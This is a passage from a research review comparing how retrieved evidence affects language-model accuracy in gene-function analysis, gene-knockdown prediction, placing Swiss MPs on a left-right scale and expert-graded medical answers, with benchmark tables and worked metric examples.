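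A researcher can check whether a model is relying on its memory of the genes by replacing their symbols with codes and keeping the descriptions, as in the "Company A" run for Marrowby. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) sets out a procedure for this, which gives each gene its own code, such as "Gene_001", and uses that code wherever the gene appears. It warns that a detail such as a mutation found in 42% of colorectal cancers can still identify the gene, in this case KRAS. Codes wouldn't solve the overlap problem, because the model could still copy terms from the descriptions.

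### Supplying the evidence first

Some of GeneAgent's developers have since built cGSA, a system that retrieves the facts before the model writes anything (Wang, Day and colleagues, 2026, *Knowledge-guided contextual gene set analysis with large language models*). It divides a list into groups of interacting genes and runs Enrichr on each group. GPT-4o then selects the results that fit the disease or experiment and names the main pathway for each group.

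cGSA scored 0.879 out of 1 for correct and complete answers on 102 gene lists from published papers, with the functions reported in those papers as the answer key. That was 37% better than GPT-4o given only gene names, but just 5% better than Enrichr without a language model, so most of the gain over GPT-4o probably came from the enrichment results. Even the 5% difference may not come from better reasoning about the genes, because only cGSA received information about the disease or experiment.

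cGSA did make the results much shorter. It produced an average of 15 pathways per list, while Enrichr returned 107 and g:Profiler 683. Two experts judged 83% of cGSA's pathways to be functionally related to those in the original papers. For someone who would otherwise have to read 107 pathways, this is a practical benefit, though about one in six of the selected pathways was still unrelated.

cGSA's scores also distinguished real gene sets from random ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average relevance score was 8.31 for real sets, 6.79 when half the genes were random and 0.64 when all of them were. GPT-4o's confidence barely changed in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but there it had to propose the functions itself. For this test, cGSA received the definition of the correct GO term and scored how well its results fitted. Recognising that random genes don't fit a stated function is easier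 than realising that no function fits them. A score of 6.79 is also above the researchers' own threshold for moderate relevance, so a biologist might not notice that half the genes didn't belong.

Li and colleagues compared GeneAgent with a system that supplies the evidence first, using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their system, GBOR-RAG, runs enrichment tests on seven databases and takes the top 20 terms from each. It then selects a connected network of terms and genes by maximising

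total value of the terms and genes − total cost of the links between them

More significant terms have a higher value, and a penalty on links keeps the network small. The network averages 37 terms and genes, compared with 1,467 when the researchers pooled the top terms and their genes. The model receives this evidence as text and writes its explanation from it.

On 42 gene-expression datasets, another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the supplied evidence supported each claim. It found support for 90% of GBOR-RAG's claims and 71% of GeneAgent's. GBOR-RAG's reports had about one unsupported claim each, and GeneAgent's had about six. But GeneAgent's reports were longer and averaged 14 supported claims, compared with 8 for GBOR-RAG. The two systems also retrieved different evidence, so a true claim could count as unsupported because the system hadn't retrieved the relevant record. Li and colleagues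 stress that the measure doesn't show whether a claim is biologically correct. They also didn't test the model with gene names alone, so the study can't show how much a newer model gains from added facts.

The main argument for writing a draft first is that a model may have learned something that the databases don't contain. Hu and colleagues had 260 experimental gene sets for which no significantly enriched GO term shared even 10% of the genes. GPT-4 confidently proposed a function for 97 of them. A system restricted to GO annotations would have had few relevant annotations to use, and one that checked GPT-4's proposals against GO might have rejected the correct ones.

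For little-studied genes, that advantage is small because a draft from memory is likely to be mostly guesswork. The check can remove a false claim, but it may miss a relevant annotation if the draft never mentions the function. Supplying the evidence first gives the model something to work from, but it doesn't prevent every unsupported claim. Chin, Chen and Lassmann (2026), in *GeneInsight*, describe a system that retrieves annotations and has the model summarise only those, and they still tell users to check each summary against its sources.

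Either approach also needs a way to report that the genes have no known function in common. A researcher can test this by running the system on random lists of the same length and counting how often it names a function anyway.

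## Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

A model asked to name the shared function of a gene group can copy much of its answer from the supplied text. It is harder to predict whether turning down one gene will increase, decrease or not affect another's activity, because databases describe both genes accurately but rarely contain the answer. In the main study of this problem, a model that had only descriptions of the genes did no better than guessing, but it did modestly better when given results from related experiments.

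### The experiment and the score

An active gene produces RNA, and the amount of RNA is called the gene's expression. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers knock down one gene, meaning they lower its expression, and measure the RNA of thousands of other genes in each cell. They repeat this for many genes and compare the results with untreated cells. The experiments are expensive, so a model that could predict their results would help researchers choose which ones to run.

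*Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) turns gene-knockdown experiments into a benchmark called PerturbQA. It covers four human cell lines, including leukaemia cells (K562) and liver cancer cells (HepG2), and a fifth dataset treats groups of K562 genes as single units. The two main questions are whether knocking down gene A changes the expression of gene B and, if it does, whether B goes up or down. The researchers set aside a quarter of the knocked-down genes for testing, so the models were given no results for the knockdowns they had to predict.

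Looking up the answer is rarely possible, because only about 3% of the tested gene pairs physically interact and the results for two of the cell lines came out after the researchers had downloaded their databases.

The main score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a given gene, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen knockdown that changed the gene than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

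Suppose two knockdowns changed a gene and three did not. A model scores the first two 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a knockdown that changed the gene with one that did not. The model ranks four of these pairs correctly, ties one and ranks one incorrectly. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Wu and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each measured gene and averaged the results.

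### Descriptions and results

The paper's own method, SUMMER, has three steps. First, a language model writes two summaries from each gene's database entries, one covering what knocking down the gene might affect and the other covering what might affect the gene.

Next, software retrieves up to 15 results from the training experiments. Up to five involve genes similar to both A and B, up to five involve a knocked-down gene similar to A, and up to five involve a measured gene similar to B. Genes count as similar if they share many neighbours in a knowledge graph.

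Finally, Llama 3 8B, a small and now outdated model, receives the summaries and results and works through five questions, such as which of the tested knockdowns most resembles this one and which genes it changed. The model then answers yes, no or insufficient evidence. The researchers averaged three runs with different retrieved results.

The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the five datasets:

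| Method | Does the gene change? | Does it go up or down? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and two solved examples, no written reasoning | 0.50–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Summaries, with written reasoning | 0.48–0.51 | 0.45–0.53 |
| Retrieved results averaged, no language model | 0.55–0.64 | 0.50 |
| SUMMER | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.69 |

With summaries alone, the model did no better than chance, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. The summaries gave it plenty of information about what each gene does but none about how cells had responded to similar knockdowns. Wu and colleagues didn't run the model with gene names alone, so the study can't show whether the summaries helped.

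Gene descriptions can still be useful when combined with known outcomes. GenePT, an earlier method, trains a simple statistical model on known outcomes and embeddings of text about each gene. It scored 0.54–0.58 on whether a gene changes and 0.53–0.58 on the direction of the change. Text about a gene can indicate which other genes it resembles, which helps once the outcomes for those genes are known.

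Averaging the retrieved results predicted whether a gene changes better than the summaries did in all five datasets. The language model in SUMMER added little beyond that average. It scored 0.06 higher than the average in HepG2 cells, 0.02 or 0.03 higher in two other datasets, the same in one, and 0.03 lower on the gene groups.

SUMMER predicted the direction of change much better than averaging did, which suggests that the model's reasoning helped, but the gap may exaggerate how much. Averaging scored exactly 0.50 in all five datasets, with no variation between runs. A method that gave every knockdown the same score for a given gene would produce this result, so the baseline may have failed to use the information in the retrieved results.

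Like a gene summary, Marrowby's record can be entirely accurate without showing how a tariff would affect the company. The equivalent of a retrieved result would be what happened to the costs and sales of similar instrument makers after an earlier tariff.

The retrieved results also made the model decline less often. With summaries alone, it gave no usable answer to 36% of the direction questions, compared with 3% for SUMMER. The model with summaries alone failed to answer only 2% of the questions about whether a gene changes, even though it was guessing. AUROC doesn't count wrong answers separately, so the study doesn't show how many of the former refusals became confident errors. An AUROC of 0.65 means that about a third of the pairings are in the wrong order.

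### Errors in the explanations

Wu and colleagues read 300 of SUMMER's responses and found that the model often got cause and effect backwards. Suppose gene C controls gene B, and gene A is related to C. Knocking down B should not affect A, because C acts on B and not the other way round. But the model ignores the direction of control and predicts that A will change because all three genes are connected.

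The model also confused loosely related ideas. In one response, it grouped the gene TXNIP with two genes that help mitochondria produce energy, because TXNIP is involved in oxidative stress, which is connected to mitochondria. But TXNIP plays no part in healthy mitochondrial function, so there was no reason to expect it to respond like the other two.

Another response, which the researchers printed as an ordinary example of the method, contains invented evidence. The model was asked whether knocking down AARS2 changes AAK1. The prompt included results showing that knocking down MTIF2 did not change SPHK1 and that knocking down CLPX did not change PTCD1. The model attributed both results to knocking down AARS2. It also listed AAK1 among the genes that AARS2 had been shown not to affect, although that was the question. This is hallucinated reasoning, and the retrieved results made it look better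 supported because every gene in the list was real.

### Removing the gene-frequency shortcut

Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and others hardly ever change. A model can exploit this without knowing anything about the gene or drug that caused the disturbance. Suppose gene X changes in nine of ten experiments and gene Y in one of ten. If a rule scores every question about X at 0.9 and every question about Y at 0.1, its AUROC over all 20 questions is 0.90. But every experiment has the same score within each gene, so the AUROC for each gene alone is 0.50.

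Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, tested this rule on PerturbQA and on data from skin cancer cells treated with drugs. With results from 50 drugs to learn from, the rule scored 0.99 over all the drug questions, while the best language model with a standard prompt scored 0.74. To remove the shortcut, the researchers also calculated AUROC separately for each gene, as Wu and colleagues had done, and averaged the scores.

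The standard prompt for the drug questions, taken from an earlier system called VCWorld, instructs the model to trace a path from the drug through its target to the gene, and to "focus primarily on constructing the positive mechanism". The answers from Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, were 92% yes, although only 29% of the genes had changed. A chain of plausible links connects most drugs to most genes, so a model that looks for one will usually find it.

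Yuan and colleagues conclude that such methods systematically predict too many changes. This is true of the older models they tested but not the newer ones. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini only 17%, which is too low. Although these models answered yes less often, they still couldn't tell which drugs affected a given gene.

The researchers' alternative, CORE, changes the comparison. It finds drugs or knockdowns that are close to the one in question in a knowledge graph, then divides them into those that changed the gene and those that did not. Each past experiment gets a vote, weighted by its similarity to the new one:

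score = weighted votes for a change ÷ all weighted votes

CORE averages this score with a similar one based on other genes that have a comparable pattern of responses. One version uses the result directly, and another gives a language model the votes, the most relevant experiments on each side, and paths from the knowledge graph.

One question was whether gemfibrozil, a drug that alters fat metabolism, changes GADD45B, a gene that helps regulate cell division and cell death. With the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered yes. CORE's votes were 0.38 for a change and 3.35 against, a score of 0.10. The score from similar genes was 0.09, so the two scores averaged 0.095. The model answered no and gave that average as the probability.

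The standard prompt also included results for GADD45B with other drugs, some positive and some negative. CORE sorted and weighted such results and calculated a score, which the model was told to keep unless it had a clear reason to change it. CORE's arithmetic therefore contributed a lot to the model's correct answer.

The overall results on the drug data, worked out from the published accuracy and answer rates, look impressive at first:

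| Method | Right | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, standard prompt | 75% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, CORE | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Gene frequency only, no language model | 98% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 mini gave far fewer wrong answers with CORE and declined to answer less often. But CORE's prompt includes how often the gene had changed in past experiments, and that figure alone does just as well. The fall in confident errors is useful, but it doesn't show that the model understood what each drug does.

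The scores within each gene are a better test of that. Yuan and colleagues multiply a language model's score by the share of questions it answered, so a model that guesses on 90% of questions and declines the rest gets 0.45. The figures in brackets undo this by dividing by the share answered:

| Data and model | Standard prompt | CORE with the model | CORE votes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.56 (0.56) | 0.57 |
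| Drugs, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 (0.54) | 0.55 (0.57) | 0.57 |
| K562 knockdowns, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.49 (0.51) | 0.61 (0.63) | 0.71 |

On the drug data, most of GPT-5.4 mini's apparent gain came from answering more questions. That can't explain its much larger improvement on the K562 data, from 0.51 to 0.63. The votes alone did better still, averaging 0.70 across the four cell lines. They also improved with more past results, as their score on the drug data rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when they could draw on all 114 available drugs instead of 50.

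The standard prompt for K562 was based on SUMMER, which scored 0.60 on K562 in the original study with an older model. The difference may be partly because Wu and colleagues averaged three runs, while Yuan and colleagues used one. A single yes-or-no answer leaves many ties, which pull the score towards 0.5.

When the model departed from the votes, the outcome depended on what else was in the prompt. For the drug mitoxantrone, the votes on the gene GADD45A were almost even, but the knowledge graph contained a direct link recording that the drug increases the gene's activity, and the model correctly answered yes. Elimusertib was missing from the knowledge graph, so CORE substituted drugs with similar names. The resulting score was 0.41, but the model wrongly gave a probability of 1 that the gene would change. The paths in that prompt belonged to a different drug, like a record describing another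 company called Marrowby Instruments.

### Pathways chosen for the cell

Besides descriptions and past results, a prompt can include pathways, which are chains of links between genes, such as "A activates B, and B suppresses C". If this chain holds in the cell, knocking down A should lower B and therefore raise C. Pathways give the causal direction that SUMMER's summaries often lacked, but many links hold only in some cell types.

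*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing pathways to suit the type of cell helps. The software multiplies the strength of each link between two genes by how active both genes normally are in that type of cell, then looks for the strongest chains of links. Models had to predict whether a gene's activity would rise, fall or stay the same after a knockdown or drug treatment.

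The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the three possible answers, so guessing gives about 0.33. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on experimental outcomes and written explanations. They then tested it on ten sets of questions with different pathways in the prompt:

| Pathways in the prompt | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.677 |
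| General | 0.666 |
| Chosen for the cell's state | 0.681 |
| Chosen to match the real outcome | 0.792 |

Compared with giving the model no pathways, giving it general ones lowered its score slightly, and giving it ones chosen for the cell raised its score by only 0.004. The gain was larger, from 0.710 to 0.743, for unfamiliar knockdowns in an unfamiliar type of cell. But that set had only 361 questions, and only 24 of them involved genes that stayed the same, so a few answers could account for much of the difference.

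The last row uses information that nobody would have in practice. For genes that changed, the researchers kept only pathways whose links implied the observed direction, so a model that followed each link correctly could work out the answer. The score of 0.792 shows that better-chosen pathways could help a lot, but also that the model still made many mistakes when the pathway implied the right answer.

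Training on outcomes improved scores far more than providing pathways did. The untrained model scored 0.364 with pathways chosen for the cell. Training on outcomes alone raised this to 0.613, and adding explanations raised it to 0.681. These scores combine all genes, so the trained model may have learned how often each gene changes, which is the shortcut Yuan and colleagues identified. Using a larger model didn't make up for the lack of training. On a smaller set of 1,991 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.386 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.437.

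Kim and colleagues also compared each explanation with a reference pathway. They counted the reason as correct if its links formed a connected chain and included at least half of those in the reference. The table shows how often the answer and the reason disagreed:

| Model | Pathways for the cell | Right reason, wrong answer | Wrong reason, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 3% | 27% |
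| Untrained | Yes | 53% | 3% |
| Trained | No | 10% | 46% |
| Trained | Yes | 29% | 2% |

The pathways greatly improved the untrained model's explanations but barely improved its predictions, whose score rose from 0.343 to 0.364. The model copied the links into its explanation and then drew the wrong conclusion. Anyone who checked only the explanations would conclude that context had nearly solved the problem, but users would still get a wrong answer most of the time.

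An expert checked 160 of the reference pathways against published research and judged 58% supported, 39% uncertain and 3% unsupported. A model can therefore lose credit for a valid explanation that follows a different pathway, or gain credit for copying a doubtful one.

### Well-known and obscure genes

Added facts might still matter more for genes that a model knows little about. To examine this, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AROMA*, counted how often each gene appears in the titles and abstracts of 26 million biomedical papers. They trained a model on PerturbQA's results and tested it with and without added information, including gene descriptions, pathways, and numerical representations of gene networks and protein sequences.

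Their score, macro F1, averages how well the model identifies genes that go up, go down and stay the same, and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The table compares genes in the top 20% by number of mentions with those in the bottom 40%:

| Cell line | Well-known genes, without → with | Obscure genes, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| K562 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| HepG2 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
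| Jurkat | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| RPE1 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.56 → 0.71 |

The added information helped more with obscure genes in all four cell lines, as retrieval did with obscure subjects in PopQA. The researchers removed the text and the numerical representations together, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the text. In a separate test, adding only the text raised the average score from 0.68 to 0.71, and adding everything raised it to 0.73.

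These gains seem to conflict with SUMMER's results, where descriptions alone were no better than guessing. The main difference is probably that AROMA's model had already learned from hundreds of thousands of experimental results. A description of an obscure gene could help it recognise a similarity to genes whose responses it had learned, whereas Llama had no such results in SUMMER's summaries-only test. Testing the same model with AROMA's text before and after training, and scoring each gene separately, would check this explanation and show whether the gains remain without the gene-frequency shortcut.

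## Placing Swiss members of parliament on a left-right scale

Accurate descriptions of genes did little to help a model that had no results from similar experiments. For politicians, a party label alone predicts most of a member's votes, so other facts add little to a prompt that already names the party. In a 2026 study of the Swiss parliament, records from a political database barely changed GPT-5's average error, although they did reduce some of its largest errors.

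### Comparing senators in pairs

The idea goes back to Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, a study now mainly of historical interest. They gave ChatGPT the names, parties and states of two US senators and asked which was more liberal, then repeated this for all 5,151 pairs of 102 senators. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches, turned the answers into a scale:

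chance that ChatGPT calls A more liberal than B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the positions of senators A and B. If A is one unit more liberal than B, the chance is 73%. Software looks for the positions that best fit all the answers.

The resulting scale correlated at 0.967 with scores calculated from the senators' votes. Most of that correlation comes from the wide gap between the parties. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, got similar results by giving GPT-3.5 a list of names without parties (0.97 overall, and 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties). But people write a lot about US senators, and Wu, Nagler and colleagues warn that a model may not know enough about every member of a parliament.

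The political scientist Chris Hanretty soon tried the method on British Conservative MPs, who all share a party label. *What does ChatGPT know about Conservative MPs?* (Hanretty, 2023) reports that the ranking looked sensible, with Liz Truss among the ten most right-wing, but that he decided not to use it because he couldn't trust the reasons ChatGPT gave. ChatGPT had said that Chloe Smith supported a more progressive tax system, which he hadn't heard before, and progressive taxation came up in just under 1,000 responses. The ranking may well have been roughly right while many of the reasons behind it were hallucinated.

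### What the Swiss prompt already contained

Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, studied 225 people who sat in the National Council, the lower chamber, between 2015 and 2019. They estimated each member's true position from a random sample of 1,000 recorded votes, using a model of this kind:

chance of voting yes = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (position − b)))

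For each vote, b is the point on the scale where members split evenly, and a measures how sharply the vote divides left from right. Members who vote alike end up close together. The language models had to predict the members' positions on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left).

The baseline prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, gave the member's party and party bloc (the parties that sit together as a group) as well as the name. It instructed GPT-5 to base its judgment mainly on the member's "background information" and not to rely only on the party or bloc. The prompt supplied no other background, so GPT-5 had to recall some or make it up. GPT-5 also had to return only a number, so it couldn't decline, and the study has no written reasons to check.

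The researchers then added one of three kinds of data from a knowledge graph of the parliament: the member's speeches, the proposals they had sponsored, or their memberships (party, parliamentary group, committees, chamber, canton and city). They supplied each kind either as raw data or as a summary of about 500 characters written by GPT-5.

| Added to the GPT-5 prompt | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
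|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Memberships, summary | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Memberships, raw | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Speeches, summary | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Speeches, raw | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Proposals, summary | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Proposals, raw | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The best result lowered the average error by 0.03 on a ten-point scale, and the researchers give no margin of error. The gain disappeared when they limited the raw membership data to 10, 50 or 100 randomly chosen items, which gave average errors of 0.75, 0.77 and 0.79. Sponsored proposals increased the average error. The researchers suspect that this data was too large and complex for the model, but a 500-character summary is neither large nor complex, so the summarising may have removed something useful.

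It isn't surprising that memberships helped so little, since the party and group were already in the prompt and a committee seat or home town is only a loose guide to whether someone is left or right of their colleagues. Some of the added text may not have come from the database. One summary describes the Swiss People's Party as favouring lower taxes and restrictive immigration policy. GPT-5 probably wrote this from memory, since the membership data consists mostly of names, places and dates.

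### Why the squared error fell further

With raw membership data, mean squared error fell by 30% while mean absolute error fell by under 3%. The first squares each member's error before averaging, so a few large mistakes can dominate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model places four members:

| | Errors for the four members | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
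| Without context | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| With context | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Context made three of the four estimates slightly worse, but it cut the largest error from 2.0 to 1.6. This lowers that estimate's squared error from 4.00 to 2.56, which outweighs the increases in the other three squared errors.

Something similar happened with one Social Democrat whose votes put him at 9.0. GPT-5 placed him at 6.5 without the membership summary and at 7.1 with it, so its squared error fell from 6.25 to 3.61. This improvement is worthwhile because the model can't decline to answer in this study, which makes large misses the closest equivalent to serious confident errors. GPT-5's estimate was still almost two points from his true position.

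The rank correlation compares only the order of the members. If three members belong at 1, 5 and 9 and a model puts them at 3, 5 and 7, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 but the average error is 1.33. A model can therefore order the members correctly and still put them at the wrong points on the scale. O'Hagan and Schein had this problem with GPT-3.5, whose scores sometimes ran from −5 to 5 and sometimes from −10 to 10, so they standardised the scores from each run before making any comparisons.

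GPT-5 seems to have had a milder form of the problem. When the researchers added three randomly chosen members with their true scores to the baseline prompt, its average error fell from 0.75 to 0.61 and its squared error from 1.06 to 0.61, while the rank correlation stayed at 0.94. These three examples about other people lowered the average error by nearly five times as much as the membership summary did. Adding that summary to the examples only lowered the average error from 0.61 to 0.58. The researchers describe the results with examples as brittle, and more examples didn't always help.

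### The party average

A much simpler method, giving each member the average true position of their party, beat every version of GPT-5. Its average error was 0.30 and its rank correlation was 0.97. Using the average for each member's whole bloc did almost as well, with an average error of 0.33.

Comparing the models with the party averages isn't fair, because the averages come from the votes that the models had to predict. The averages also seem to include the member's own votes, in which case a party's only member gets a perfect prediction, though this hardly matters for a party of 50. Someone who wants to place members of a new parliament has no such averages, so the comparison doesn't show that a language model would be useless there. In the gene experiments, averaging retrieved outcomes without a model was a fairer test, since the model had seen the same outcomes.

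The 0.30 is how far members typically sit from their own party's average. GPT-5's error was more than twice that, so it must have misplaced whole parties, invented differences between members of the same party, or both. The prompt encouraged the second mistake by telling the model not to rely only on the party. A better experiment would put the party averages in the prompt and test whether facts about individual members bring the error below 0.30.

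Even when given the memberships, GPT-5 generally placed the Greens further left than their votes did. The Greens are reputed to be left of the Social Democrats, but in these years they often voted closer to the centre. Models reproduce party reputations well. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rank European parties from their names and countries alone, and the ranking matched expert surveys better than it matched the parties' manifestos. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) makes the related point that positions drawn from a model's memory are closer to how people perceive politicians than to how politicians behave. Some of GPT-5's errors may therefore be reasonable estimates of how parties are perceived rather than how they vote. Voting records might correct these errors, but committee lists won't.

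### Smaller models

Smaller models did worse with the same baseline prompt. Qwen3-32B had an average error of 1.11 and Qwen3-8B 1.20. Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, had an error of 2.01, not much better than the 2.29 from placing every member at the overall average. Adding three scored examples lowered the error for both Qwen models but raised it to 2.47 for Apertus-8B.

The researchers tested added context on only one of these, Qwen3-8B, and reported only the root mean squared error. Raw data from the graph reduced this error by 16–22%, compared with 9–17% for GPT-5. Even after the largest reduction, Qwen3-8B's error was about 1.18, higher than GPT-5's error without any added data (1.03). Sponsored proposals, the least useful data for GPT-5, helped Qwen3-8B most.

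Yuan and colleagues conclude that smaller models depend more on outside information. That fits the pattern with obscure subjects in PopQA, since a small model has probably stored less about Swiss politicians. But the small model also had more large errors to reduce, and the study doesn't show whether the facts about each member caused the reduction.

### Were the unknown members the ones who gained?

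The Swiss study didn't measure how familiar the model was with each member. Some of the 225 members are nationally known, and others probably appear in little English or even German text, so a small average gain could hide a large one for the obscure members.

The closest evidence is *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025), which had models play individual members and predict how they voted on 47 proposals. Each prompt included speeches from the debate, with names and parties removed. The model could vote for, vote against or abstain, and abstaining counted as a vote, not a refusal to answer. The score is weighted F1, a version of the F1 score from the gene experiments that gives common options more weight. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting a vote in favour scores 0.666.

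Unlike the Swiss researchers, they included a name-only run. The model was Llama 3.1 8B:

| Facts in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and country | 0.684 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| All seven facts | 0.728 |

Giving the model only the national party produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain from giving it all the facts. The Swiss baseline already included the party, which is probably the main reason the database added so little to it. Longer context didn't help large models either. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.793 with the short list of facts and 0.779 with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article, but the smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with the summary.

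To estimate the model's familiarity with each member, Kreutner and colleagues gave it only the member's name and checked whether its reasoning ever mentioned the correct European group. It did for 150 of 653 members.

| European group | Members whose group the model mentioned | Score, name only | Score, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 55% | 0.746 | 0.795 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 26% | 0.778 | 0.788 |
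| The Left | 24% | 0.527 | 0.618 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 21% | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Renew (liberal) | 16% | 0.883 | 0.888 |
| ECR (conservative) | 9% | 0.382 | 0.436 |
| ID (far right) | 9% | 0.222 | 0.411 |

The model's tendency to vote yes explains the differences in gains between groups better than familiarity does. Without a persona, it supported all but one of the 47 proposals, which is usually the right guess for a Renew member but often the wrong one for a member of the far-right group, ID. ID was the least familiar group and gained most, but the other groups' gains don't follow that pattern. Renew's members were also fairly unfamiliar and gained almost nothing, while the Greens were the most familiar and gained more than any of the three centrist groups.

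The familiarity measure is also crude. Because each member had dozens of votes and the model answered each question three times, it had many chances to mention the right group by luck. The extra facts improved predictions even for the 150 members whose group the model had mentioned, so some of the benefit may come from making it use what it already knows.

The facts changed the explanations more than the votes. Llama mentioned the member's national party in 0.14% of its responses when given only a name, and in 51% when given all the facts. In one example from the larger Llama model, the prompt correctly described a member of Sinn Féin, an Irish left-wing party. The model wrote a fluent case for a law on restoring nature, citing the member's duty to the Irish people, and voted in favour, but the real member had voted against it.

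A researcher could test whether obscure members gain most by first measuring how familiar each member is, for example with NameRank, and then comparing the gains of well-known and unknown members within the same party, to hold the party label constant. This would take only one extra set of questions about the 225 names the Swiss team already has.

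## Retrieval systems checked by doctors and lawyers

GPT-5 returned only a number for each Swiss politician, so nobody could check its reasons. Doctors and lawyers need reasons and sources they can look up. In two large studies, professionals graded complete answers that AI systems had written from retrieved sources. Commercial legal research tools made fewer errors than a general model without retrieval, but still made many. In medicine, giving a model retrieved passages made its answers slightly worse. The systems in both studies are now old, but the graders recorded where in the process the errors arose, which an accuracy score can't show.

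### Sixteen passages for each medical question

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts graded answers to 200 questions. Half were real questions that patients had sent to doctors online. The other half imitated the US medical licensing exam, which gives a patient's history and symptoms and asks what is wrong or what to do. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers.

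In the runs with retrieval, a search tool built for biomedical text added 16 passages to the prompt. They came from research articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks, the medical reference StatPearls, and Wikipedia. For each question, the graders also had a list of points that a complete answer must include. The lists contained 1,925 points in total. Doctors wrote the lists for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted those for the exam questions from expert explanations.

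The experts made 80,502 separate judgments:

| Stage | What the experts judged | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether each passage supports each essential point | 30,800 |
| Selection | Which passages each reference in an answer came from | 26,032 |
| Answer, factuality | Whether each statement is true | 15,970 |
| Answer, completeness | Whether each answer covers each essential point | 7,700 |

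Hundreds of these judgments can concern a single question, so their total overstates the size of the study. The comparison of answers with and without retrieval is based on 200 questions.

Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions). A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one essential point. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. All the passages together supported only a third of the essential points, so the models rarely had sufficient context.

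The models were also poor at picking out the relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 4.4 of the 16 passages on average, of which 2.6 were irrelevant (a precision of 41%), and it missed about half of the relevant ones (a recall of 49%). Llama had a precision of 43% and a recall of 28%. Both models did better than random selection, which would give a precision of about 22%.

Some references, 10% of GPT-4o's and 38% of Llama's, didn't come from the passages. The researchers searched for these online and couldn't find 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of Llama's. Many of the missing ones had made-up titles or authors. Nearly three in ten of all Llama's references were therefore untraceable, even though the prompt contained 16 real sources.

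Retrieval then lowered every measure of the final answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers that cover every essential point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential points covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

Without retrieval, 68% of GPT-4o's answers and 39.5% of Llama's were free of factual errors. With retrieval, GPT-4o's share fell to 62%. The scores don't separate refusals from other incomplete answers, but this fall means that more answers contained at least one false statement. It is a net change of 12 answers, some of which could be chance, and experts who graded the same statements agreed only moderately about which were true. The results are therefore better evidence that this kind of retrieval brought no large benefit than that it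 did harm.

### How the passages did harm

Kim and colleagues sorted the essential points by what had happened to the evidence for them, then compared how often each model covered them without and with retrieval:

| Evidence for the point | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

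The gains for cited evidence result partly from the sorting, since a model that cites a passage has usually used what it contains. The last row doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the search. When the search missed the evidence for a point, Llama often left out that point, even though it had included it from memory when it had no passages. Useless passages similarly led Qwen to get many questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

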